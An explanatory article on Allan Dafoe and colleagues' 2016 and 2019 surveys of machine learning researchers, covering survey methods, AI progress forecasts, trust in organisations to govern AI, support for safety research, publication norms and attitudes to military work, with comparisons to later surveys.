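# Allan Dafoe's surveys of machine learning researchers on AI ethics, governance and progress

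## How the surveys were made, 2016 to 2019

Allan Dafoe and several colleagues surveyed hundreds of machine learning researchers in 2016 and again in 2019. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Both times, Dafoe and his colleagues asked the researchers what they expected of AI, and in 2019 they also asked how the researchers thought the world should govern it. Every respondent had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The 2019 survey led to two main papers, a 2021 paper on ethics and governance and a 2022 paper on forecasts of AI progress.

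According to the Oxford Martin School's profile *Allan Dafoe*, Dafoe taught at Yale, where he worked on peace between great powers, and then became founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that began at the University of Oxford and is now an independent non-profit. He was still at Oxford when the 2019 survey went out. By June 2022, when the forecasting paper appeared, he had joined DeepMind, one of the companies that respondents had rated for trust. GovAI lists his current post as Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance at Google DeepMind.

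### Why ask researchers

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that machine learning researchers' opinions matter to policy because people close to a technology can spot its risks early, build technical remedies and choose which employers to work for. They compared these researchers with the networks of experts who helped set norms for nuclear weapons and for chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. They could also point to a 2018 petition, signed by more than 3,000 Google employees, against the company's work on a Pentagon computer-vision project.

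Researchers' attitudes are worth knowing even if they are mistaken, because researchers may act on them, but their forecasts tell us about the future only if they are reasonably accurate. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) conceded in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the report of the 2016 survey, that experts in a long-running study of political prediction did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. They hoped for better in AI because long-run progress in many technologies has been regular, and because pooled guesses tend to beat those of a randomly chosen individual. Neither reason shows that the people who build AI predict its course better than other informed people do.

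### The 2016 survey

Grace, Dafoe and their three coauthors set out to survey everyone who had published at either conference in 2015. Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, they contacted 1,634 researchers, and 352 (21%) responded. They paid respondents to complete a questionnaire that took about 12 minutes. The invitation did not mention the survey's subject, because researchers with strong views about the future of AI might otherwise have been the most likely to reply. Most respondents (82%) worked in academia.

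The central question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", which, in the 2016 definition, exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to consider what would be feasible rather than what society would adopt, to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to assume that no major disruption would halt scientific work.

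The pooled answers gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence within nine years and a 50% chance within 45. Grace and colleagues also asked a smaller group when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and there the 50% point was 122 years away. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the gap of more than 70 years suggests that many respondents had no settled date in mind and that their answers depended on how the question was worded.

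### The 2019 survey

The second survey had two groups of respondents. The main sample came from researchers with papers at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences. The panel came from the 352 people who had answered in 2016, which let the team see whether individuals had changed their minds. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Forecasting AI Progress* that they knew of no earlier survey that had gone back to the same people for a second AI forecast. Eighty-four of the 352 replied, and the team could match 49 of them to their earlier answers.

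The survey ran from 16 September to 13 October 2019. The researchers sent invitations by email and offered a $250 gift card to one in ten respondents, chosen by lottery. The median respondent took about 17 minutes, and 524 people completed at least part of the survey.

The two papers give different response rates for those 524 respondents. In the governance paper, Zhang and colleagues report a 17% response rate from 3,030 people contacted, including the 2016 respondents. In the forecasting paper, they report 20% from 2,652 people, all authors from the 2018 conferences. They do not reconcile the figures in either paper. Adding the 352 panel members to the 2,652 gives 3,004, which is 26 short of 3,030. The 17% figure is safer to quote because its base explicitly includes both groups.

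Each respondent saw only part of the questionnaire. They rated five governance problems drawn at random from a list of 13, and five organisations from a longer list. Each was also asked about two of three military uses of AI and forecast when AI would reach three milestones, such as writing a bestselling novel. This design let the survey cover many topics in 17 minutes, but some items received few responses. At most about 200 people can have rated any one governance problem, and the milestones averaged fewer than 40 forecasts each.

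A technical error left some questions out of the version that part of the sample received. The team sent a corrected survey, which people completed between 10 and 14 March 2020, so some answers were collected about five months after the rest. The forecasting paper is based on 296 of the 524 respondents. Of the others, 214 had not answered the forecasting questions, 12 gave probabilities that did not rise with time, and two typed text that nobody could interpret.

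The team registered its analysis plan on the Open Science Framework, a public repository. Registration makes it harder for researchers to try several analyses and report only the most striking result. In the forecasting paper, the team made one important change to the plan, using a different method to pool forecasts, but also published the results of the planned method.

Funding came from the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and the Minerva Research Initiative, a US Defense Department programme. The forecasting paper lists further support, including the Long-Term Future Fund and an OECD fellowship. Some military funding therefore supported a survey that asked researchers how much they trusted militaries and whether they would do military work. The Minerva grant supported the work of one coauthor, Michael Horowitz, as he and his colleagues disclosed in a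 companion paper, *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021). That paper used the same 524 respondents to study where AI researchers would consider moving, and found that the United States was by far the most popular destination.

Outsiders cannot rerun the analysis, because the team did not release individual answers. It had promised respondents privacy and had told its ethics boards that it would not share individual-level results. The promise matters more here than in most surveys because the population is small, and a person's country, workplace and citation count might be enough to identify them. Zhang and colleagues instead published breakdowns by demographic group. Readers can use these to compare academics with industry researchers on one question, for example, but not to test new hypotheses about how one person's answers to different questions are related.

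For some questions, the governance paper compares the researchers with the American public. The data on the public come from a Center for the Governance of AI (2019) survey, for which YouGov questioned a nationally representative group of 2,000 adults between 6 and 14 June 2018. The centre also registered that analysis in advance, and Zhang and Dafoe (2019) said in *Appendix A* where to find the full data and code in a public archive. The comparison is useful but loose. The public answered 15 months before the researchers did, and the questions were similar but not always identical. The public respondents all lived in the United States, whereas the researchers worked or studied in 27 countries. Zwetsloot and colleagues counted 209 of the 524 researchers as residents of the United States, 54 of the United Kingdom and only 21 of China.

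### Who answered, and who did not

To see how respondents differed from non-respondents, the team collected public information on all respondents and a random sample of 446 people who had not replied. Men made up 91% of respondents and 89% of non-respondents, so the gender imbalance reflects the field rather than who chose to reply. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to be academics (80% against 68%) and current PhD students (a third against a fifth), and they had a lower average h-index (14.4 against 19.7). (A researcher has an h-index of 14 when 14 of their papers have at least 14 citations each.) When the team considered all the characteristics together, academic employment and a lower h-index were still associated with replying, but the association with being a PhD student was no longer statistically significant.

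Zhang and colleagues saw no evidence of "concerning levels of response bias". That is fair for the traits they measured, although the sample leans towards junior and academic researchers. The lean could distort the results if junior researchers think differently from senior ones. They did not seem to in 2016, at least about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, since neither seniority nor citation count predicted a respondent's forecast.

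Forecasts did differ by where people had studied. In 2016 the pooled 50% date was 30 years away for respondents with a first degree from Asia and 74 years away for those with one from North America. This matters little for the 2019 survey as a whole, since 39% of respondents and 43% of non-respondents had studied in Asia. It matters more for the panel, because only 14% of the 2016 respondents who came back had first degrees from Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not. The panel's forecasts may therefore be later than those of the full 2016 group, though comparing each person's answers with their own earlier ones avoids part of the problem.

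A demographic comparison based on web pages cannot detect differences of opinion that those pages don't reveal. Someone who worries about AI, or who enjoys questions about governance, may be more willing to spend 17 minutes on a survey than a colleague of the same age, country and citation count who finds the subject tiresome. With a 17% response rate, a view held by 60% of respondents could be held by anywhere from 10% to 93% of everyone contacted, if nothing is assumed about those who didn't reply. The extremes are implausible, but narrowing the range requires assuming that people who didn't reply think much like respondents with similar careers. The demographic comparison makes that assumption more plausible but doesn't test it.

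The survey may also underweight industry researchers who build products and seldom write papers, because it sampled people who had published at NeurIPS and ICML. Grace and colleagues compared their 2016 result with a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who had asked a broader range of AI and robotics experts almost the same question. The median dates were within a few years of each other, which offers some reassurance about the forecasts. The governance questions have no equivalent check, because the 2016 survey hardly covered them.

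### From three answers to one forecast

For the main sample in 2019, the team replaced the 2016 definition with one for "human-level machine intelligence". Machines reach this level when they can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do each task in 2019. The tasks are those in O*NET, a large database of what current occupations require, and the team told respondents to leave out any that law or custom reserves for humans. The team kept the 2016 wording for the panel so that its answers could be compared over time.

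The new definition is easier to meet. Machines must do almost all tasks instead of every task, are measured against the median worker, and no longer have to be cheaper. Other things being equal, forecasts under the new definition should therefore be earlier, so similar dates from the two surveys do not by themselves show that opinion was unchanged.

Both surveys asked for dates in two ways. In the fixed-probabilities framing, a respondent says how many years it will take for the chance of the event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years framing, the respondent says how likely the event is within given periods: 10, 20 and 50 years for the main sample, and 10, 20 and 40 for the panel. (The published accounts of 2016 disagree here. Grace and colleagues give the periods as 10, 25 and 50 years, while in the forecasting paper Zhang and colleagues give 10, 20 and 40.)

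The framing affected the answers in both surveys. Logically it should not have, because both versions collect three points on the same curve, the chance that the event will have happened by each future year. The analysts found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which framing is more accurate, so they combined the two.

They then fitted a curve to each person's three answers, using the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and climb towards 100%. Two numbers define each curve. The shape determines how it rises, for instance at once or after a slow start, and the scale stretches it along the time axis. The researchers chose these numbers by least squares, minimizing the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three answers. When the shape is 1, the chance that the event has happened within t years is 1 − e^(−t/scale).

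The surveys combined these individual curves into a single forecast in different ways. In 2016, Grace and colleagues took the mean of all the curves' probabilities for each year. In the forecasting paper, Zhang and colleagues instead took the medians of the curves' shape and scale parameters separately, then drew the curve defined by those two medians.

To see the effect of the change, suppose three people have curves with shape 1 and scales of 15, 60 and 240 years. The table shows how many years each curve takes to reach a given probability.

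| Curve | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with scale 15 | 2 | 10 | 35 |
| Person with scale 60 | 6 | 42 | 138 |
| Person with scale 240 | 25 | 166 | 553 |
| Median parameters (2019 method) | 6 | 42 | 138 |
| Averaged probabilities (2016 method) | 4 | 36 | 295 |

The median shape is 1 and the median scale is 60, so the 2019 method reproduces the middle person's forecast. The 2016 method averages all three people's probabilities. At 36 years these are 91%, 45% and 14%, which average 50%. At 138 years the first person's probability is nearly 100%, the second's is 90% and the third's is 44%, which average 78%. The average doesn't reach 90% until year 295, because the third person's probability rises so slowly. The two pooled forecasts reach 50% six years apart and 90% more than 150 years apart.

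Zhang and colleagues said they left their registered plan because earlier research had produced evidence that the median method yields more accurate forecasts, and because the method is simpler to compute and less sensitive to outliers. In the example, changing the third person's scale from 240 years to 2,400 would not move the median curve, but it would push the 90% point of the averaged curve to nearly 2,900 years. However, the median curve describes something like a typical respondent and leaves out most of the disagreement between respondents, so its steepness doesn't mean that researchers as a group agree.

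In the real data, the two methods gave similar midpoints. The 50% date from the 2016 answers was about 2061 when the team averaged the probabilities and 2058 when it reanalysed the answers with median parameters. The far ends of the curves are less reliable with both methods, because every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%. The fitted forecast therefore can't reflect a respondent's view that machines may never reach human level.

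## Whom researchers trust to govern AI

In the 2019 survey, Zhang, Dafoe and their colleagues asked respondents to suppose that certain organisations were "in a position to strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI", and to rate how far they trusted each one to do so in the public's best interests. The scale was 0 (no trust at all), 1 (not too much), 2 (a fair amount) and 3 (a great deal). The team said they wanted to know whether researchers expected an institution to act benevolently and with integrity, assuming it had the power to act. A high score for the United Nations (UN) therefore doesn't show that researchers thought it capable of governing AI.

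### The trust scores

The table gives the mean scores for 13 of the 21 organisations on the list. The last column shows how much the American public trusted the same organisations to manage AI, according to the 2018 survey.

| Organisation | Researchers' mean | 95% margin of error | US public's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-governmental scientific associations | 2.12 | ±0.12 | 1.35 |
| Intergovernmental research body like CERN | 2.08 | ±0.12 | 1.27 |
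| European Union (EU) | 1.98 | ±0.12 | not asked |
| Partnership on AI | 1.89 | ±0.12 | 1.35 |
| UN | 1.74 | ±0.16 | 1.06 |
| OpenAI | 1.50 | ±0.16 | not asked |
| Microsoft | 1.43 | ±0.14 | 1.24 |
| DeepMind | 1.37 | ±0.18 | not asked |
| Google | 1.35 | ±0.14 | 1.20 |
| US government | 0.94 | ±0.14 | 1.05 |
| Facebook | 0.58 | ±0.12 | 0.91 |
| Baidu | 0.50 | ±0.10 | not asked |
| Chinese government | 0.38 | ±0.12 | not asked |

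CERN is the European particle physics laboratory, which many states fund jointly. The Partnership on AI is a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups.

Each respondent saw only about five names, so between 99 and 134 people rated each organisation in the table. The margin of error on the difference between two scores is roughly 0.2 points, which is wider than the margin on either score. OpenAI and Google are only 0.15 apart, so chance could account for the order of the four most trusted companies, and it could also account for the order of the top three organisations. The EU's lead of 0.24 over the UN is less likely to be due to chance. If researchers trusted the two equally, a gap that large would appear about 1% of the time. Sampling error cannot plausibly explain the large drops in trust from scientific bodies to companies such as Google, and from those companies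 to the US government and Facebook.

The two highest scores, for scientific associations and a "CERN for AI", need some care in interpretation. The survey's example of a scientific association was the AAAI, a professional society for AI researchers, so respondents were partly rating their own colleagues. No CERN for AI existed, so it had no past failures that could lower its score. Zhang and colleagues noted that the most trusted bodies played a relatively small part in developing and managing AI. They meant "European Union" to include universities inside its borders as well as its governing institutions, but respondents saw only the name.

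Respondents outside the United States also rated the government and military of the country where they worked. They gave the government 1.33, about the same as Google's score, and the military 0.83. Researchers in industry did not trust the companies more than academics did. The 37 industry researchers who rated Google gave it 1.25, and 97 academics gave it 1.40, a difference well within the margin of error.

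### Researchers and the American public

Researchers and the public disagreed most about the military. The 56 respondents who worked in the United States and rated the US military gave it an average of 0.73, while the public gave it 1.56, its joint highest score for any organisation. Researchers trusted the UN more than the public did, giving it 1.74 compared with 1.06. The public's view of the military may have little to do with AI. Zhang and colleagues cited a poll in which 83% of American adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in the military to act in the public interest in general.

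The surveys differed in ways that could affect these gaps. The public rated its confidence in the military to develop AI and in the UN to manage it, while researchers rated both on a single question about shaping AI. The public also answered in 2018, before OpenAI announced its change from a non-profit to a "capped-profit" company, which limits what investors can earn.

For some companies, Zhang and colleagues combined the public's answers about developing and managing AI into one score. Their combined score for Facebook, 0.78, is lower than both of the scores it combines (0.85 and 0.91), so the table above uses only the answers about managing AI.

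The international make-up of the researchers' sample does not seem to explain the gaps over the military and the UN, though the published breakdowns allow only a partial check. The 52 respondents who worked in the United States and rated the UN gave it 1.77, and the 22 raters with a first degree from an American university gave it 1.73. The 17 people with American first degrees who rated the US military gave it 0.92. Researchers also differ from the average American in education, age and sex, and the comparison doesn't adjust for any of these, so it doesn't show that knowledge of AI causes the disagreement.

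### Where respondents had studied

Trust in Chinese institutions depended heavily on where respondents took their first degree. Those who studied in China gave the Chinese government a trust score of 1.30, compared with 0.14 from those who studied in the United States. The scores for the internet company Tencent were 1.59 and 0.54, respectively.

People who had studied in China trusted Western companies more as well. Zhang and colleagues pooled the ratings of seven Western and three Chinese companies and fitted a regression, which implies these averages:

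| First degree from | Western companies | Chinese companies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.16 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| China | 1.56 | 1.29 | 0.27 |

The gap is much narrower among researchers who studied in China, but it still favours the Western companies. In the main text, Zhang and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for the difference between the two gaps. The coefficient and standard error in their supplement imply a p-value of about 0.005, which is weaker but still good evidence.

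The pooled result is based on 440 ratings by 159 people, but the scores for single organisations are based on very few ratings. Only 14 people who had studied in China rated the Chinese government, and only nine rated DeepMind. Many of those who had studied in China had since left, and very few respondents lived there, so this group's answers are a poor guide to what researchers working in China think.

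Respondents with first degrees from Asia gave the EU a trust score of 2.15, compared with 1.96 from those with first degrees from Europe and 1.68 from those with first degrees from North America, so the EU's high score did not come from Europeans favoring it. Each group had about 30 people.

### Which problems need managing

The team also asked how important it was for "tech companies and governments to carefully manage" 13 issues over the next ten years. The scale again ran from 0 to 3, where 2 meant somewhat important and 3 very important. Between 147 and 179 researchers rated each issue.

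| Issue | Researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in criminal justice | 2.59 | 2.53 |
| Safety of autonomous vehicles | 2.58 | 2.56 |
| Critical AI system failures | 2.57 | 2.47 |
| Data privacy | 2.55 | 2.62 |
| Surveillance | 2.53 | 2.56 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2.47 | 2.58 |
| Fake and harmful online content | 2.47 | 2.53 |
| Accuracy of medical diagnosis | 2.45 | 2.52 |
| Cyber attacks | 2.40 | 2.59 |
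| Value alignment | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| Unemployment from automation | 2.27 | 2.50 |
| Bias in hiring | 2.18 | 2.54 |
| US-China competition | 1.77 | 2.52 |

The order near the top means little, because only the bottom three, from unemployment down, scored significantly lower than the safety of autonomous vehicles after the team corrected for multiple comparisons. The public's scores are even closer together, with only 0.15 points between the highest and lowest.

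Value alignment, which the questionnaire described as making sure that AI systems are "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values", came tenth, though its score of 2.35 still falls between somewhat and very important. Researchers may have expected companies and governments to have less to manage in this area within ten years than in criminal justice, where officials were already using algorithms. The survey has no follow-up question to test this.

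US-China competition is the only real outlier. Zhang and colleagues suggested that their wording may have lowered the score, because researchers could believe the risk was real but doubt that careful management by companies and governments would reduce it. That is reasonable, but the public gave 2.52 on a similar question. The wording can explain the gap between the two groups only if researchers read the question more literally or were more sceptical of such management. The results by where respondents had studied are also inconclusive. Those who had studied in China gave 2.26 and those who had studied in the United States gave 1.90, but only 17 and 39 people answered, and the difference was not statistically significant. The European figure was 1.59.

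Ratings of some other issues also varied with respondents' backgrounds. Respondents with first degrees from Europe gave surveillance an average rating of 2.81, the highest from any regional group on any issue, while those who had studied in China gave it 2.10. Across the 13 issues, men's ratings averaged about 0.3 points lower than those of other respondents, after the team adjusted for place of study and work.

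### A larger survey of researchers' worries

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that researchers at University College London ran in June and July 2024. They collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers to a large preprint server since 2020, emailed a random 99,516 of them and analysed 4,260 completed questionnaires. The sample is about eight times the size of the 2019 survey's and covers a wider field, including social scientists who study AI. The response rate is lower. The team reports 7.6%, which matches the number of people who started the questionnaire, but the answers it analysed came from about 4% of those it invited.

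O'Donovan and colleagues asked people to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI, rather than only choose from a fixed list. They sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Alignment and control accounted for 4.0%, and existential risk (human extinction or a similar catastrophe) for 3.4%. Geopolitics accounted for 0.2%, which fits the low score for US-China competition in 2019.

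Some answers raised concerns that the 2019 list had left out, such as hype (5.1%) and public misunderstanding of AI (5.4%). But the open question captures only each person's top concern, so someone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility but is slightly more worried about jobs counts only under jobs. The 3.4% measures how many people put existential risk first, not how many take it seriously. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, also noted in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few of those who mentioned misuse described who would misuse AI, or how.

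Researchers in the UCL survey were much more optimistic than the British public, surveyed by the Office for National Statistics in 2023. Only 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Yet both groups chose the same three harms most often from a list. Among researchers, 77% chose misinformation, 65% the use of personal data without consent and 59% cybercrime, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). The 2019 survey also found that researchers and the public held similar views on most problems. The UCL comparison is loose because it covers researchers from 92 countries but the public of only one, though the team found no substantial differences between its British respondents and the rest.

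The UCL paper reports no ratings of trust in particular companies or governments, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the 2019 scores. A majority of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents did agree that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting research priorities. Two-thirds thought that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world effects, and only a quarter would let companies train models on any publicly available text or images. These views are consistent with moderate or low trust in companies, but also with trust in a particular company such as Microsoft. An earlier report on the same survey, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), found that researchers and the public disagreed about who should be responsible for the safe use of AI.

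O'Donovan and colleagues also criticized earlier expert surveys, most strongly a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers led by Katja Grace, who had worked with Dafoe on the 2016 survey. In their view, asking researchers for the probability of human extinction treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are. Grace had answered similar criticism in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, arguing that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. The UCL objection applies to the forecasting half of the 2019 survey but has much less force against the trust questions, which asked researchers about their own attitudes rather than for predictions.

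### Trust since 2019

The closest later measure of experts' trust comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. In 2024 Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 US-based AI experts, whom it found among authors and presenters at AI conferences. According to eWeek, 55% of the experts and 59% of the public had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Pew Research Center (2025) also found that both groups worried regulation would fall short. The expert figure is consistent with the middling scores of 2019, but it covers companies in general and so does not measure the difference between Microsoft and Facebook, which was the more striking result in 2019.

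The American public's distrust of companies seems steady. The Next Web (2026) reported the same 59% from a newer Pew survey, in which 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. Global Government Forum reported that 51% of the British public did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest.

The public internationally now ranks the big powers in the same order as researchers did in 2019. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of data on AI, cites a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries in which a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, 37% the United States and 27% China. The review also reports that 44% of Americans in Pew's survey trusted their own government to regulate AI effectively, but 31% did when the polling company Ipsos asked in the same spring about regulating it "responsibly", the lowest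 figure among the 30 countries Ipsos surveyed. This 13-point difference shows how much wording can affect the results, and is a reason not to read a trend into those from 2018, 2019 and 2025.

Some of the organisations scored in 2019 have also changed a great deal since then. OpenAI was then a research laboratory a few months into its capped-profit structure. It launched ChatGPT in 2022, became a mass-market business and turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation in 2025. DeepMind and Google received separate scores, but Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023, so the two scores now largely concern one developer. Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021 and later released large AI models. The EU received its score of 1.98 before it passed its AI law in 2024. Anthropic, now a leading developer, has no 2019 score because former OpenAI employees founded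 it in 2021.

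## Safety research, publication and military work

In the same questionnaire, Zhang and colleagues asked researchers how much of their work should go towards safety, how openly they should publish, and whether they should help armed forces and intelligence agencies.

### Support for safety research

The team defined AI safety research as work that makes AI more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what its operator intends. It then asked how much priority this research should have compared with today. Of the respondents, 38% wanted more priority, 30% wanted much more, 24% wanted about the same, and 5% wanted less or much less. The other 3% didn't know.

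Only 284 of the 524 respondents received this question, so the combined 68% has a margin of error of about 5 points, and the low end of that range, 63%, is still a clear majority.

Many of these respondents knew little about the field. On a scale from 0 to 4, only 15% called themselves very familiar with it (for example, because they had worked on the topic), and 28% chose 0 or 1. Unfamiliarity does not explain the support, because people who knew more wanted slightly more priority for safety. On a scale where 1 means "more" priority and 2 means "much more", the team's regression implies an average of about 0.7 among those who had never heard of the field and 1.1 among those who knew it best.

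### Did opinion change, or only the question?

In 2016, only 47% of respondents wanted safety research to have more priority. Zhang and colleagues described the increase since then as significant, but warned that it might be due to their definition of safety research, which they had rewritten after consulting safety researchers.

| | 2016 survey | 2019 survey |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Research that aims mainly to minimize AI's risks, not to improve its capabilities | Research that makes AI more robust, more trustworthy and better at following its operator's intentions |
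| Examples | Interpretability for the sake of safety; long-term existential risks; formal verification of AI; policy research on public benefits | Interpretability; robustness to unfamiliar or hostile inputs; matching the operator's true intentions |
| Who should prioritize it | Society | Industry, academia and governments, for instance |

The 2019 definition of safety research is easier to support because it includes work such as making image classifiers reliable in fog, which a researcher who dismisses talk of human extinction can still want. The 2016 definition named existential risk as an example and excluded work that mainly improves capabilities.

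Two later surveys by AI Impacts, a research group that also took part in the 2016 survey, help to distinguish differences of opinion from effects of question wording. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reused the 2016 definition and surveyed authors from the same two conferences. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues gave some respondents the 2016 definition in 2023 and others a version with one extra example, about bias in AI models. Answers to the two versions did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined all 1,329.

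| Survey | Definition | Less or much less | About the same | More | Much more | More and much more combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | 11% | 41% | 35% | 12% | 47% |
| 2019 | 2019 | 5% | 24% | 38% | 30% | 68% |
| 2022 | 2016 | 11% | 20% | 35% | 33% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2016, with and without an extra example | | | | | 70% |

(The published figures for 2016 vary slightly. Grace and colleagues give 47% in their table and 48% in their text, and AI Impacts later gave 49%.)

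Support therefore rose by about 20 points between 2016 and 2022 on the same wording, so the new definition cannot explain that rise. The surveys don't show how much of it had happened by 2019. Opinion may already have shifted by then, with the new definition making little difference, or the new definition may have raised the 2019 figure and opinion shifted over the next three years. The share who wanted less priority was about 11% both times with the 2016 definition and 5% with the 2019 one, which slightly suggests that wording mattered. The team could have tested this by giving each definition to half of its respondents.

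The rise may also understate the change in attitudes. Each survey asked how much priority the field should have relative to the present, so if it was receiving more attention in 2022 than in 2016, a person who wanted "more" in 2022 was asking for a higher level than one who wanted "more" in 2016. But the 2022 respondents were mostly different people, so some of the rise may reflect newcomers to machine learning rather than researchers who changed their minds.

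Respondents to the same surveys also rated a more specific problem, based on an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He argues that a highly capable system may do great harm while pursuing a goal its designers specified badly, because "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". The share who gave this problem one of the top two ratings for importance was 39% in 2016, 58% in 2022 and 54% in 2023. Yet only 27% of the 2022 respondents thought it more valuable to work on than other problems in AI, up from 8% in 2016. Far more respondents wanted more safety research in general than wanted to put this problem first, which is consistent with the middling rank of value alignment among the governance issues in the 2019 survey.

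### Review before publication

The 2019 survey took place during an argument about whether AI researchers should publish everything. In February that year, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that generates text. OpenAI released only a smaller version with the paper, citing the risk of malicious use, and withheld the full model for about eight months. Most respondents answered the survey during that period.

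Zhang and colleagues asked whether research institutions, including companies, governments and universities, should practise "pre-publication review". They defined this as a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publishing any work that has some chance of adverse impacts. The discussion had to meet three conditions:

- The lead and senior authors take part.
- It lasts at least an hour.
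- It can lead to real decisions, such as leaving out parts of the research.

Taking into account downsides such as the demands on researchers' time, 59% of respondents agreed that institutions should do this (20% strongly) and 33% disagreed (14% strongly). Most of the rest said they didn't know. Support was higher among people who knew more about safety research and among those who wanted it prioritized more.

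The proposal that won this majority was mild. Only the authors had to attend the discussion, and the proposal did not say who would decide whether a paper had some chance of doing harm, so an author who saw no danger might never start one. The answer scale also had no neutral option, so some of the 39% who "somewhat" agreed may have had only a slight preference. NeurIPS went further in 2020, when it required authors to submit impact statements and rejected four papers on ethical grounds after review by ethics advisers. The survey came before that policy and does not show whether respondents would have accepted outside reviewers with the power to reject a paper.

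The team also asked how openly researchers should share seven aspects of their work. Each person rated three aspects, so each aspect was rated by between 143 and 174 people. On the scale, 3 means that researchers are encouraged to share the aspect, 4 that they need a very strong reason not to, and 5 that they must share it every time.

| Aspect of research | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| High-level description of methods | 4.81 |
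| Results | 4.63 |
| Detailed description of methods | 4.52 |
| Algorithms | 4.30 |
| Code | 3.74 |
| Training data | 3.54 |
| Trained model | 3.46 |

Most respondents (84%) said researchers must share high-level methods every time, but only 22% said so of trained models. The average answer for trained models was still above "encouraged", so the low figure does not indicate opposition to releasing them. The other 78% may have had reasons other than fear of misuse. For example, a company may want to protect a product, and a hospital may be unable to release a model trained on patients' records. The team did not ask for reasons, but respondents who wanted more safety research were no less supportive of openness than the others, which suggests that fear of misuse was not the main reason.

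The 45 respondents with first degrees from Asia gave trained models an average score of 4.04, compared with 3.16 from the 34 with first degrees from North America. A gap this large between groups of this size is unlikely to be due to chance.

The answers about review and openness are compatible, because reviewers can still hold back the code, the data or the model even if researchers must nearly always describe their methods and results. OpenAI did roughly this with GPT-2 when it published the paper and delayed releasing the full model.

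### Military and intelligence work

The survey asked whether respondents supported or opposed researchers in their country working on three applications: lethal autonomous weapons for the military, surveillance technology for intelligence agencies, and algorithms to improve military storage and transport. It defined lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can target and fire on their own once a human has activated them.

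| Answer | Autonomous weapons (306 people) | Surveillance (289) | Logistics (281) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly oppose | 58% | 20% | 6% |
| Somewhat oppose | 16% | 21% | 8% |
| Neither | 14% | 26% | 36% |
| Somewhat support | 7% | 22% | 24% |
| Strongly support | 1% | 7% | 20% |
| Don't know or no answer | 5% | 5% | 6% |

Researchers distinguished sharply between military uses of AI, although they had little trust in militaries. More of them supported logistics work than opposed it, even though the question mentioned transporting weapons as well as food. Zhang and colleagues noted that a separate survey of AI professionals in the United States also found more opposition to battlefield uses than to other uses.

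Different groups ranked the three kinds of military work in much the same order, but some felt more strongly than others. On a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support), people with first degrees from Europe averaged −1.46 on weapons and those who had studied in China averaged −0.89. Academics and industry researchers averaged almost the same on weapons (−1.31 and −1.29), but industry researchers were more opposed to surveillance work (−0.54, compared with −0.19 for academics).

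Anyone who opposed an application then selected from a list the actions they would take if their organisation decided to work on it.

| Action | Weapons, opponents only | Weapons, all asked | Surveillance, all asked | Logistics, all asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid working on the project | 75% | 55% | 29% | 10% |
| Express concern to a superior | 69% | 51% | 29% | 9% |
| Sign a petition | 61% | 45% | 25% | 7% |
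| Resign or threaten to resign | 42% | 31% | 11% | 2% |
| Join a public protest | 40% | 29% | 13% | 3% |
| Speak out publicly | 34% | 25% | 14% | 3% |

The two figures for resignation over weapons refer to the same group of about 95 people, who make up 42% of the 225 opponents who saw the list and 31% of the 306 people asked about weapons. The 31% figure rests on the reasonable assumption that everyone who did not oppose the work was unwilling to resign.

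The share of respondents who said they would resign or threaten to resign over a decision to build autonomous weapons is weak evidence of how many would leave. A single option covered both resigning and threatening to resign, and respondents could select as many actions as they liked without consequence. Most also worked at universities, which are unlikely to decide to build such weapons.

### Project Maven

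The survey also covered Google's decision, after the 2018 staff petition, not to renew its contract for Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage. Of the 453 people who received this question, 59% supported the decision (38% strongly), 9% opposed it and 23% were neutral.

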